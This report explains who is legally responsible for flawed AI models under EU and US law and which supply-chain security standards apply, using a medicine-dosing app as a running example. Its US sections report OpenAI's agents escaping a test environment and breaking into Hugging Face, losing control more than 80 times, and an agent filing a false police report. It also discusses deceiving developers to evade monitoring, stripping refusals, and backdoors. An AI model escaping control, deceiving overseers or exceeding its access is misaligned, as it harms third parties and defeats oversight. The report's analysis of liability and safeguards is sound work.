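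Under the Commission's draft guidance, whether a change is a substantial modification depends on its effect on security risk and purpose, not its size or complexity. In one of the guidance's examples, an update that lets a dashboard control machines, rather than only display their data, is substantial because it changes the dashboard's purpose. Fine-tuning a general chatbot to control medical pumps would be a similar case. But fine-tuning a model to resist a known jailbreak resembles a security update, which usually isn't substantial, and training it to write shorter answers may not affect security at all. Fine-tuning is therefore a good reason to check for a substantial modification, but weak evidence that one has happened.

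CMS's rule also assumes that the original model was a product on the market. If the developer published it as non-commercial open-source software, there was no such product to modify. The modifier might still be a manufacturer, but only because it supplies its own software commercially.

An integrator that fine-tunes a model before building an app is the manufacturer of the whole app, whether or not the fine-tuning was substantial. Whether the fine-tuning is substantial matters most for someone who fine-tunes a commercial model and sells the result as a model. Under the final guidance, that person's duties cover only the modified part, unless the change affects the security of the whole product. This rule is fairly easy to apply to an adapter, but full fine-tuning may leave no unmodified part for which the original manufacturer would remain responsible.

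### Model providers under the AI Act

The AI Act applies to general-purpose models whether people download them or use them through an API. Its main duties fall on the provider, who develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Since 2 August 2025, providers of new models have had to

- keep technical documentation for the authorities,
- give companies that build on the model information about its abilities and limits,
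- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and
- publish a summary of the training data.

Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of the most powerful models, which the act describes as having systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

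Open-source providers don't need to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies, unless their model has systemic risk. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify for this exemption, they must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. They don't have to publish the training data, so the question about source code under the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't arise under the AI Act. A model can therefore meet the definition of open source in only one of the two laws.

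The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the licence conditions for the open-source exemption. A licence can require credit, but it can't ban commercial use or require very large companies to get separate permission. Llama 4 doesn't qualify because its licence has such a permission rule. The provider also can't charge for the model or make money from it in certain other ways. Kimi K2's licence is a harder case, because large companies only have to display the model's name, which is a form of credit.

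Because of the exemption, a company that builds on an open model may have only the model card and the training summary, while one that builds on a closed model has a right to information about that model. The summary describes the main sources in general terms, so it probably wouldn't help the engineers find the text that led to a wrong dose.

### The one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify how much someone must change a model to become a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies a model using more than a third of the computation used to train the original becomes the provider of the modified model. Their duties cover only the modification, so they would have to document their own training data, for example, but not the original developer's.

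A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each weight and each token. If the base model in the medicine example has 8 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took about

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. The threshold is a third of this, or $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. Suppose the modifier trains on 10 million tokens of questions and answers, three times over. This takes

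$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{7}) = 1.44 \times 10^{18}$$

operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the modifier would have to train on 5 trillion tokens. If it didn't know the original figure and couldn't estimate it, it would use a third of $10^{23}$, the amount of training above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose. It would still be far below the line.

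Cursor's Composer 2 is one of the few known models that would cross the threshold of one-third of the base model's training compute. Cursor's training used roughly three times as much compute as the training of the base model, Kimi K2.5, which is about nine times the threshold. Cursor would therefore be a provider if it supplied Composer 2 in the EU.

Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Removing a model's refusals takes very little compute, and quantization involves little or no training, so neither makes anyone a provider under the one-third rule. If three companies in turn each add 30% of the original compute and the authorities judge them separately, none becomes a provider either, although together they have added 90%. The Commission's test for the Cyber Resilience Act is less precise but more relevant, because it considers how a change affects risk. The advantage of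 the one-third rule is that a small company can be fairly sure it has no provider duties without hiring a lawyer.

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act do not change this rule. They came from a Commission proposal of November 2025 and mainly postpone the duties for high-risk systems, until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. If the tablet app is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, the integrator will eventually have these duties as well. The one-third rule is in guidelines rather than in the act, so the Commission could change it without new legislation.

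Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce model providers' duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order its withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An order to withdraw an open-weight model wouldn't remove existing copies.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

An injured user can seek compensation under the new Product Liability Directive if the product was placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under rules from 1985, which didn't make clear whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, including AI systems and software used through the cloud. A model offered through an API can therefore be a product under the directive even if it falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

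The manufacturer is liable even if it wasn't careless. The user has to show that the app was defective, that he was injured and that the defect caused the injury. This could be very hard with a language model, so the directive eases the burden of proof. A court can order the integrator to disclose evidence, such as its test results, and will presume a defect if it refuses. A court can also presume that the app was defective or that the defect caused the injury if the technical details make proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The integrator can't avoid this liability through a contract or licence disclaimer.

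The integrator could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although some countries may not allow this defence. It might work for a well-hidden backdoor, but it would be weak for a dose that the model got wrong once in 200 answers, since repeated testing would probably have revealed the error.

Makers of defective components can be liable alongside the integrator, and the user can claim the full amount from any of them. The user could sue the modifier too if it supplied its model commercially and the flaw came from its training data. It is also uncertain whether a file of weights counts as a product, because the directive's definition excludes mere information, including source code. A publisher could argue that weights are only information, though a court might well disagree if they came as part of a working AI system.

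The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If the developer, the modifier and the repackager all supplied their work this way, the integrator would be the only one of the four liable to the user, even if a volunteer made the faulty component. This seems reasonable, since the integrator chose the file and earned money from it, but it may be a small company with no insurance. A large developer that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services may not be exempt, because a court might consider the release commercial.

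Missing updates can also lead to liability. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that a product wasn't defective when it went on the market. This defence fails if the defect comes from a lack of security updates that the manufacturer could have supplied. The preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act makes the same connection. If attackers start using the backdoor in the tablet app in March and the integrator still hasn't dealt with it in June, the integrator may be liable for an injury in June, even if nobody knew of the backdoor when the app came out.

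A directive takes effect through national laws, and the 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025. Progress varies, and states often miss such deadlines. If his country were late, the user generally couldn't rely on the directive itself against a private company. A court would have to interpret the old national law as consistently with the directive as it could, but that might not be enough for software to count as a product. EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, lists the measures each government has reported.

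### Who owes what in the medicine example

The table applies when the developer and the modifier are companies that publish their weights free of charge under Apache 2.0, the repackager is an unpaid individual, the base model has no systemic risk, and the app isn't a medical device. The last column covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 in countries that have passed the necessary laws.

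| Party | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Probably nothing if weights aren't software; a steward's duties if they are open-source software; possibly a manufacturer's duties otherwise | Copyright policy and training summary | Nothing if the release is non-commercial; otherwise liable for a defective component |
| Modifier | As for the developer | Nothing as a model provider, because its training is far below one third of the original | As for the developer |
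| Repackager | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Integrator | Reports exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents now; all other manufacturer duties from December 2027 for new or substantially modified apps | Must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI; no duties as a model provider | Compensates the user, then may try to recover money from commercial suppliers |
| User | No duties; should receive security updates for the support period | No duties | Can claim compensation, but must prove the injury and, unless a court presumes them, the defect and the causal link |

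## Who is responsible under United States law

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's three laws. If the user in the medicine example lived in Ohio, his lawyers would mostly rely on state law, much of which judges developed in cases about cars, machinery and careless conduct. A few states have added laws for the largest AI developers, and the federal government can restrict models through export controls and its own purchasing.

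### Contract and negligence

The user's only contract is with the integrator, and it probably limits what the user can claim. The integrator took its model under an "as is" licence. It would also struggle to recover purely financial losses, such as refunds and the cost of replacing the model, outside contract law. Most states apply some form of the economic loss rule, which usually prevents a business from bringing a negligence or product liability claim against a supplier whose faulty product only cost it money.

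A negligence claim doesn't require a contract. The user has to show that someone owed him reasonable care, failed to take it and thereby injured him. A well-known test comes from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Skipping a precaution is careless if

$$B < PL,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm it would prevent, and $L$ the size of that harm. Suppose the tablet app answers 10,000 questions about doses in a year and gets one in 200 wrong, which makes 50 wrong answers. If one in 25 of those leads to a hospital stay costing $40,000, the expected harm is $80,000. Paying a pharmacist to check a few thousand answers before launch might cost $20,000, so an integrator that skipped this check was careless. Real cases rarely have such neat figures, but an integrator that knew what its app was for is clearly the easiest party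 to sue.

The modifier comes next, because it trained the model on questions about medicines and could foresee that people would rely on the answers. The developer can reply that it had never heard of the app and had no control over the 4-bit copy. Negligence law has no general exemption for unpaid work, so even the repackager could be liable, though it wouldn't be under the EU's product liability rules. But the user's lawyers would first have to find out who runs the repackager's account, and that person may have no money.

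### Whether a model is a product

Under strict product liability, a commercial seller that was careful can still be liable for a defective product. The rule applies most clearly when one item differs from its design, as a corrupted copy of the weights would. If every copy of the model gives the same wrong dose, the error is more like a design defect. In many states, the user would then have to show that a safer design was feasible, perhaps by pointing to a similar model that gets the dose right. The user could also argue that the seller knew of the danger and failed to warn him.

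These claims fail if the app is a service or information rather than a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. The court contrasted the guide with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. A dosing app resembles the guide in some ways and the charts in others.

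In May 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida refused to dismiss product liability claims against a chatbot company in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued after her 14-year-old son, who used the company's chatbots, killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in the conversations. This distinction could weaken the user's case in the medicine example, because the wrong dose is in the words of an answer. He would do better to argue that the app lacked a check against a table of safe maximum doses.

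The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as a component maker, because the mother alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Under the usual rule, a component supplier is liable if such participation helped cause the defect, or if the component itself was defective. A developer that uploads weights and never hears from the integrator hasn't participated, so the user would have to prove that the weights were defective when the developer released them. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court tested either ruling.

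Other plaintiffs make similar claims. On 1 June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the ten counts include strict liability, negligence and public nuisance. In a private lawsuit described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, the plaintiff claims design defect and failure to warn. She says that ChatGPT fed a stalker's delusions, and that OpenAI called her report of abuse "extremely serious and troubling" but didn't restrict his account. Neither court seems to have ruled on the product claims yet.

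Hubs have a further defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of material that others supply. It may protect a hub that hosts a flawed model, but probably not a hub that adds its own false "safe" label to the model.

### State laws on the largest developers

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier models, defined as foundation models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Under the law, anyone who trains one is a frontier developer, or a large frontier developer if they and their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

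Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new or substantially modified model that gives the model's intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and review it every year. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helps with biological weapons or escapes its developer's control. The same rules apply to API and open-weight models.

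According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the law only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks. It doesn't set a minimum standard of safety. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework, so its lawyers may advise it to commit to little in it.

California law requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most incidents the law lists involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Only this last category could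 plausibly cover the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the agents aren't known to have injured anyone.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the act now covers the same models as California's law. An earlier version also required that a model cost more than $100 million to train.

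New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Sources differ on the penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation, while the bill summary on BillTrack50 gives $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

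Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California requires them only to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model.

### Modifiers, hubs and integrators

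Nobody in the medicine example has duties under California's or New York's law. Training the base model took less than 1% of the computation needed to reach the threshold, and the modifier would have to repeat its own training about 70 million times to reach it.

Starting from a much larger base model probably wouldn't change the modifier's position. SB 53 counts fine-tuning towards a model's total computing power, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used". This most naturally means that computing power someone else used to train the base model doesn't count towards the modifier's total. On that reading, a person could remove the refusals from a frontier open-weight model in an afternoon without having to publish a report.

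California's legislature tried to cover some of the people and companies that modify existing models in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. This would have applied to a rich company that reworked someone else's model, but not to someone who did a small fine-tuning job in an afternoon.

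The RAISE Act does not cover hubs and integrators unless they train frontier models themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only use, host, license or build on other people's models are not frontier developers.

The developer may still have to report an incident that involves somebody else's derivative. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act, she wrote that a report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). This concession is sensible because a developer of open weights may learn of a derivative only from the news.

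The high threshold spares small companies the paperwork, but better training methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. SB 53 acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

These laws also do little for an injured person. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, and the penalty clause names only large developers. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) contrasts this with SB 1047, which would have gone further in making developers liable for downstream harm. SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so an injured person could use a developer's published framework as evidence in a negligence case and quote the legislature's statement that safety depends partly on developers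 "taking due care". The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act contains the same words.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion into Hugging Face. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws and not SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The other covers public nuisances, which are activities that interfere with a whole community's safety or comfort, such as polluting a river.

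The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It says OpenAI knew that its models behaved unpredictably and could carry out cyberattacks, removed their safeguards for testing, and ran them in an environment they could escape from. According to the state, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state says that throughout this period OpenAI was assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control.

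The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other affected organisations, including the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation. OpenAI has warned dozens more that its agents entered their systems.

California is asking a court to make OpenAI change its practices, surrender profits, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalties for 80 would total $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled. The order to change its practices would probably matter more than the money, because it could set conditions for testing that no statute contains.

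OpenAI has responded in the press, but apparently not yet in court. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. That other labs have the same problem is a weak defence to the nuisance claim, since a factory usually can't excuse its pollution by showing that its neighbours pollute too. It may help OpenAI more when the court considers what precautions were reasonable.

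Four non-profit groups had made the wider argument four days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. Its examples include an agent that filed a false report with the Philadelphia police. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property, so the groups may have trouble getting past the first stage.

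Neither case concerns a flaw in a downloaded model. The harm in July came from OpenAI's own testing, so the court won't have to divide responsibility among a developer, a modifier and an integrator. The deception claim could also apply to companies further down the supply chain, because a modifier that advertised tests it never ran might be violating the Unfair Competition Law too.

### Export controls and Chinese models

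The federal government can also take a model off the market quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration now has a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. An integrator that depended on either model lost access to it for 19 days, even if its own product had no faults.

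Such an order couldn't recall an open-weight model. Export rules also generally exempt software and technology that anyone can freely obtain, so they may not cover a model at all once its weights are published.

The main proposal for foreign models is to restrict who may use them. In a report of 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models and would need years to remove them. They recommended banning the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). A procurement ban would bind contractors without making the models illegal for anyone else.

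A developer's nationality is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence of a flaw in a particular model's weights. A government could pressure a developer to plant a backdoor, and nobody can yet reliably rule one out by inspecting the weights, so the operator of a power station might reasonably refuse the model. An API run from China adds the risk that the provider sees every question, whereas weights on the integrator's own servers don't send anything back by themselves. A supplier's conduct can also be a reason for caution, and the allegations against OpenAI show that this applies to American companies too. To demonstrate a flaw, someone has to reproduce the bad behaviour in a specific set of weights, wherever they came from.

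A ban based on a model's origin would also depend on lineage records that are often missing. A contractor could buy an American product without knowing that it contained a fine-tuned Qwen model, just as users of Cursor's Composer 2 didn't at first know that it was built on Kimi. The rule would have to specify whether it covered a model distilled from Qwen, which contains none of Qwen's weights, and whether an American company could make a Chinese model permissible by inspecting and retraining it.

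### Proposals to make developers liable

Three main proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, stands out because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

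This rule fits the July attack well, because Hugging Face was a third party and OpenAI hadn't intended its agents to break in. The rule is much harder to apply to the medicine example. The user asked the app a question and got a bad answer, so he may not count as a third party, and the model that answered him was two steps removed from the developer's. The effect on open-weight models would depend largely on whether developers were also liable for what derivatives do.

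Supporters of developer liability point out that the developer knows most about a model and can do most to make it safe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) favours strict liability, so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness in a training process they can't see. He also argues that a developer couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't deter it enough. He therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

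Opponents of developer liability worry most about open release. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune in 2024 that developers can't predict every use of their models, and that SB 1047 would hold them responsible for other people's misuse. A developer that gives its weights away can't monitor users, close accounts or raise prices to pay for insurance, as an API provider can. If it were liable for every derivative, its safest choice would be not to publish the weights.

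That is a strong objection to liability for everything a derivative does, but a weak one to liability for flaws already in the released weights, because a developer can test for those before publishing. If the base model gives the wrong dose, it seems fair to ask whether the developer should have caught the error. If the error appears only after the modifier's training or the repackager's rounding, the developer shouldn't be liable for it.

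A broad rule could also undermine the House chairmen's goal of building up American open models. American courts can easily make an American developer pay, but they would struggle to collect from a company with no assets in the country. If liability led American developers to stop releasing open models, integrators would probably use more Chinese weights, and their injured customers would have one fewer company they could realistically sue.

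## Which supply-chain security standards exist for AI

American courts often consider what careful companies in the same business normally do when deciding whether an integrator was careless. The Cyber Resilience Act requires European manufacturers to make products secure but does not specify how. Standards are supposed to fill in the details in both cases. Several now cover AI models, but most are voluntary.

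### The documents by legal force

European harmonised standards have the most force. Official standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request to support a particular law, and a product that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Other formal standards, such as ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The same is true of guidance from government agencies such as NIST, the US standards agency, and of specifications from industry groups. Individual drafts, such as those submitted to the IETF, have no official backing and expire after six months unless renewed.

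| Document | Issuer and date | Status in early December 2026 | Who should do what | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Backed by law** | | | | |
| Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act | CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, requested in 2025 | Late, many still drafts | Manufacturers secure products and handle vulnerabilities | Usually the manufacturer, sometimes an outside assessor |
| Standards for the AI Act | CEN and CENELEC, first due in August 2025 | Late | Providers of high-risk systems protect them against attack | Depends on the type of system |
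| **Formal standards** | | | | |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI, December 2025 | Current, voluntary | Developers and operators secure models throughout their life | Apparently no official certification scheme |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, December 2023 | Current, voluntary | Organisations manage the risks of AI they make or use | Independent certification bodies |
| **Government guidance** | | | | |
| SP 800-218A | NIST, July 2024 | Final, voluntary | Developers and buyers protect and check models | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
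| Cyber AI Profile | NIST, December 2025 | Preliminary draft | Organisations manage AI-related security risks | Nobody |
| AI SBOM minimum elements | G7 group, May 2026 | Published, voluntary | Authors list models and data | Nobody |
| **Industry specifications** | | | | |
| SLSA 1.2 | OpenSSF project, November 2025 | Current for software, no levels for models | Software makers record how they build programs | Users' software, and auditors if hired |
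| OpenSSF Model Signing | OpenSSF, June 2025 | In use | Publishers sign models and users verify them | Users' software |
| **Individual draft** | | | | |
| Signed records for a model's life cycle | Sharif, March 2026 | Not endorsed by the IETF | Developers and hosts sign a record at each stage | Nobody |

### ETSI's rules for other people's models

EN 304 223 builds on a UK government code of practice and on guidelines from British and American security agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU law that the standard supports. A company that follows the standard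 can therefore cite it as good practice but doesn't gain a presumption of conformity with the Cyber Resilience Act.

The standard defines a developer as any organization or individual that creates or adapts a model or AI system. The modifier, the repackager and the integrator in the medicine example would all count as developers. The integrator would probably also be a system operator, because it deploys the model.

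Developers and operators must assess the security risks of any external component they use. If an operator chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model, it must record its reasons, add protections, and share this record with its users. For example, a company that built an app on a model file from an anonymous account because no other copy fitted on a phone would have to tell its customers so. This requirement would probably lead some companies to look for a better file first.

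The standard also requires developers and operators to repeat evaluations on any released model they intend to use. This is especially helpful for quantized copies, but the standard doesn't specify how many questions to ask, so a short test could miss a rare error.

For public training data, developers must document where the data came from and how they obtained it. ETSI recommends recording each page's web address and collection time so that a developer can later check whether it used a page that turned out to be poisoned. If the base model's 15 trillion tokens came from pages of 1,000 tokens each, the list would have 15 billion entries. At 100 bytes per entry, it would need 1.5 terabytes, a small fraction of the space the text needs. The standard recommends but does not require sharing this documentation with operators, so the integrator might never see it.

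Developers must also publish hashes of model components so that recipients can verify their authenticity. Requiring signatures would have been better because they are harder to replace along with the files.

When a developer releases a security update, it has to notify operators, who pass the update on to users. It must also warn operators about threats it can't fix. Developers of open-weight models can't fully comply, because they don't know who has a copy. ETSI acknowledges that some of the rules for developers apply less to open-source models and refers readers to a separate guide.

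### NIST's guidance

NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also known as SP 800-218A, adds advice on AI to the agency's general *Secure Software Development Framework*. NIST wrote it in response to a 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST still listed the document as final when it updated the framework's web page on 13 April 2026. NIST planned to finish version 1.2 of the framework, with new practices for reliable updates, by 31 March, but the April page still listed 1.1 as the final version.

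NIST's SP 800-218A gives each task a high, medium or low priority. Before using another party's model, an organisation should verify the integrity, provenance and security of the model and its parts, including datasets and adapters, and scan and test them for malicious content. This is a high priority, as is checking training data for poisoning. Recording where the data came from is a medium priority. NIST accepts that the origin isn't always known, and says developers should record when it is unknown.

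Medium-priority tasks also include providing hashes or signatures and tracking a model's derivatives. Safe file formats appear only as something to consider under a low-priority task, which is surprising given the danger of pickle files.

NIST says the document is "not a checklist" and expects organisations to choose the tasks that suit their risks. It suggests that buyers and suppliers agree in writing on who will perform each task and how they will prove it. A hospital could negotiate such an agreement with a software company, but the integrator could hardly do so with a pseudonymous repackager and would have to do the checks itself or choose another supplier.

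The Cyber AI Profile has a wider audience, since it also covers organisations that only use AI. The preliminary draft, published on 16 December 2025, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). Under the framework's supply-chain category, organisations should rank suppliers by importance, check them before signing a contract, write security requirements into the contract and include suppliers in incident planning. The integrator would probably rank the model's supplier near the top.

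Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. The project page is now titled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* because the US administration calls AI "Super Intelligence". In mid-November the page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". Farmer and Abutouq explain in *Cyber AI Profiles* that an initial public draft has to follow the preliminary one, so the final version is probably some way off.

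### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews that an organisation uses to control its AI risks. Its controls include a process for checking that suppliers' products fit the organisation's approach to responsible AI. Other controls cover dividing responsibilities among suppliers, partners and customers, documenting data, and recording its origin. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the decision.

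Independent bodies can certify that an organisation meets the standard. They check that it has suitable processes and follows them, but the standard sets no technical pass mark for a model. A certified integrator could follow its own approval process correctly and still accept an unsigned model file after asking the model 50 questions. The standard also requires organisations to consider how their AI could harm people, so it covers harm that no attacker caused, such as a wrong dose.

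### SLSA levels and training runs

SLSA grades how much users can trust the record of a software build. Version 1.2 came out in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). The next table lists its build levels and what each might mean if applied to model training.

| Level | Software build | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No requirements | No reliable record |
| 1 | The build platform records who built the program, how, and from what main input | The training platform records the program, base model and main dataset |
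| 2 | A hosted platform creates and signs the record | The platform signs the record, so nobody can quietly swap the weights afterwards |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from build steps | Other jobs can't alter the weights, and the training program can't forge its own record |

The last column is hypothetical because, despite Google's 2023 proposal, there are no agreed SLSA levels for models. In late November 2026, SLSA listed only two new sets of levels in development, one for the machines that run builds and one for how companies bring in outside components. An integrator could treat a downloaded model as such a component. At the highest draft level, the integrator's systems would block any model that hadn't come through the approved route, but the draft doesn't require any particular scan.

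CoSAI's three signing levels are the closest equivalent to SLSA's levels for AI models. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) presents them as a staged maturity model. They mainly describe what a publisher signs, while SLSA's levels also measure how hard the record is to forge. CoSAI describes its supply-chain work as extending SLSA and NIST's framework to AI, so the two approaches may eventually converge.

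*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a training record that would list the data and how the developer sampled it, the code, the software environment, the training settings, the hardware, and the run's times and outputs. Some entries, such as random seeds, would appear only as hashes, so the developer could later prove which values it used without publishing them. Hashing hides a value only if the value is hard to guess, because anyone can hash the numbers from one to a million and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long, secret random string to the value before hashing it.

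Level 3 would protect better than ordinary signing against account theft. A thief with the modifier's login might be able to sign a malicious model in the modifier's name, but couldn't easily produce a record showing that the modifier's usual training platform had made it. Users would have to know which platform to expect and check for it.

The levels fit training less well in other respects. SLSA assumes that users can compare a build record with what they expected, such as a program's public source code, but outsiders have no such reference for a private dataset. No current level requires a complete list of inputs, so even a Level 3 record could omit the dataset that caused the wrong dose. An early version of SLSA had a fourth level that required a complete list of dependencies and, ideally, a repeatable build. A model developer could provide the complete list, but probably not a repeatable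 training run.

A program's SLSA level also doesn't cover its components. The modifier could reach Level 3 for its own training while starting from a base model with no record. According to SLSA, if the level included components, companies would have to start with the earliest one, which it considers the least risky, before anyone further along could make progress. That reasoning is weaker for foundation models, because a flaw in one base model can pass to thousands of derivatives.

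Quantization is a much better fit because it is a short, mechanical process with a few known inputs. The repackager could run it on a hosted platform and publish a signed record naming the modifier's exact weights, the program and the settings. It could keep its pseudonym, since SLSA supports pseudonymous contributors. The record would prove how the repackager made the copy, but it shouldn't count as proof of safety, which *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns about for such records in general.

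### Progress on the European standards

On 3 April 2025, the EU's three official standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, accepted the Commission's request for standards to support the Cyber Resilience Act. There are about 41, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. The bodies promised to deliver the standards at least a year before the act's main duties apply, which would mean by 11 December 2026.

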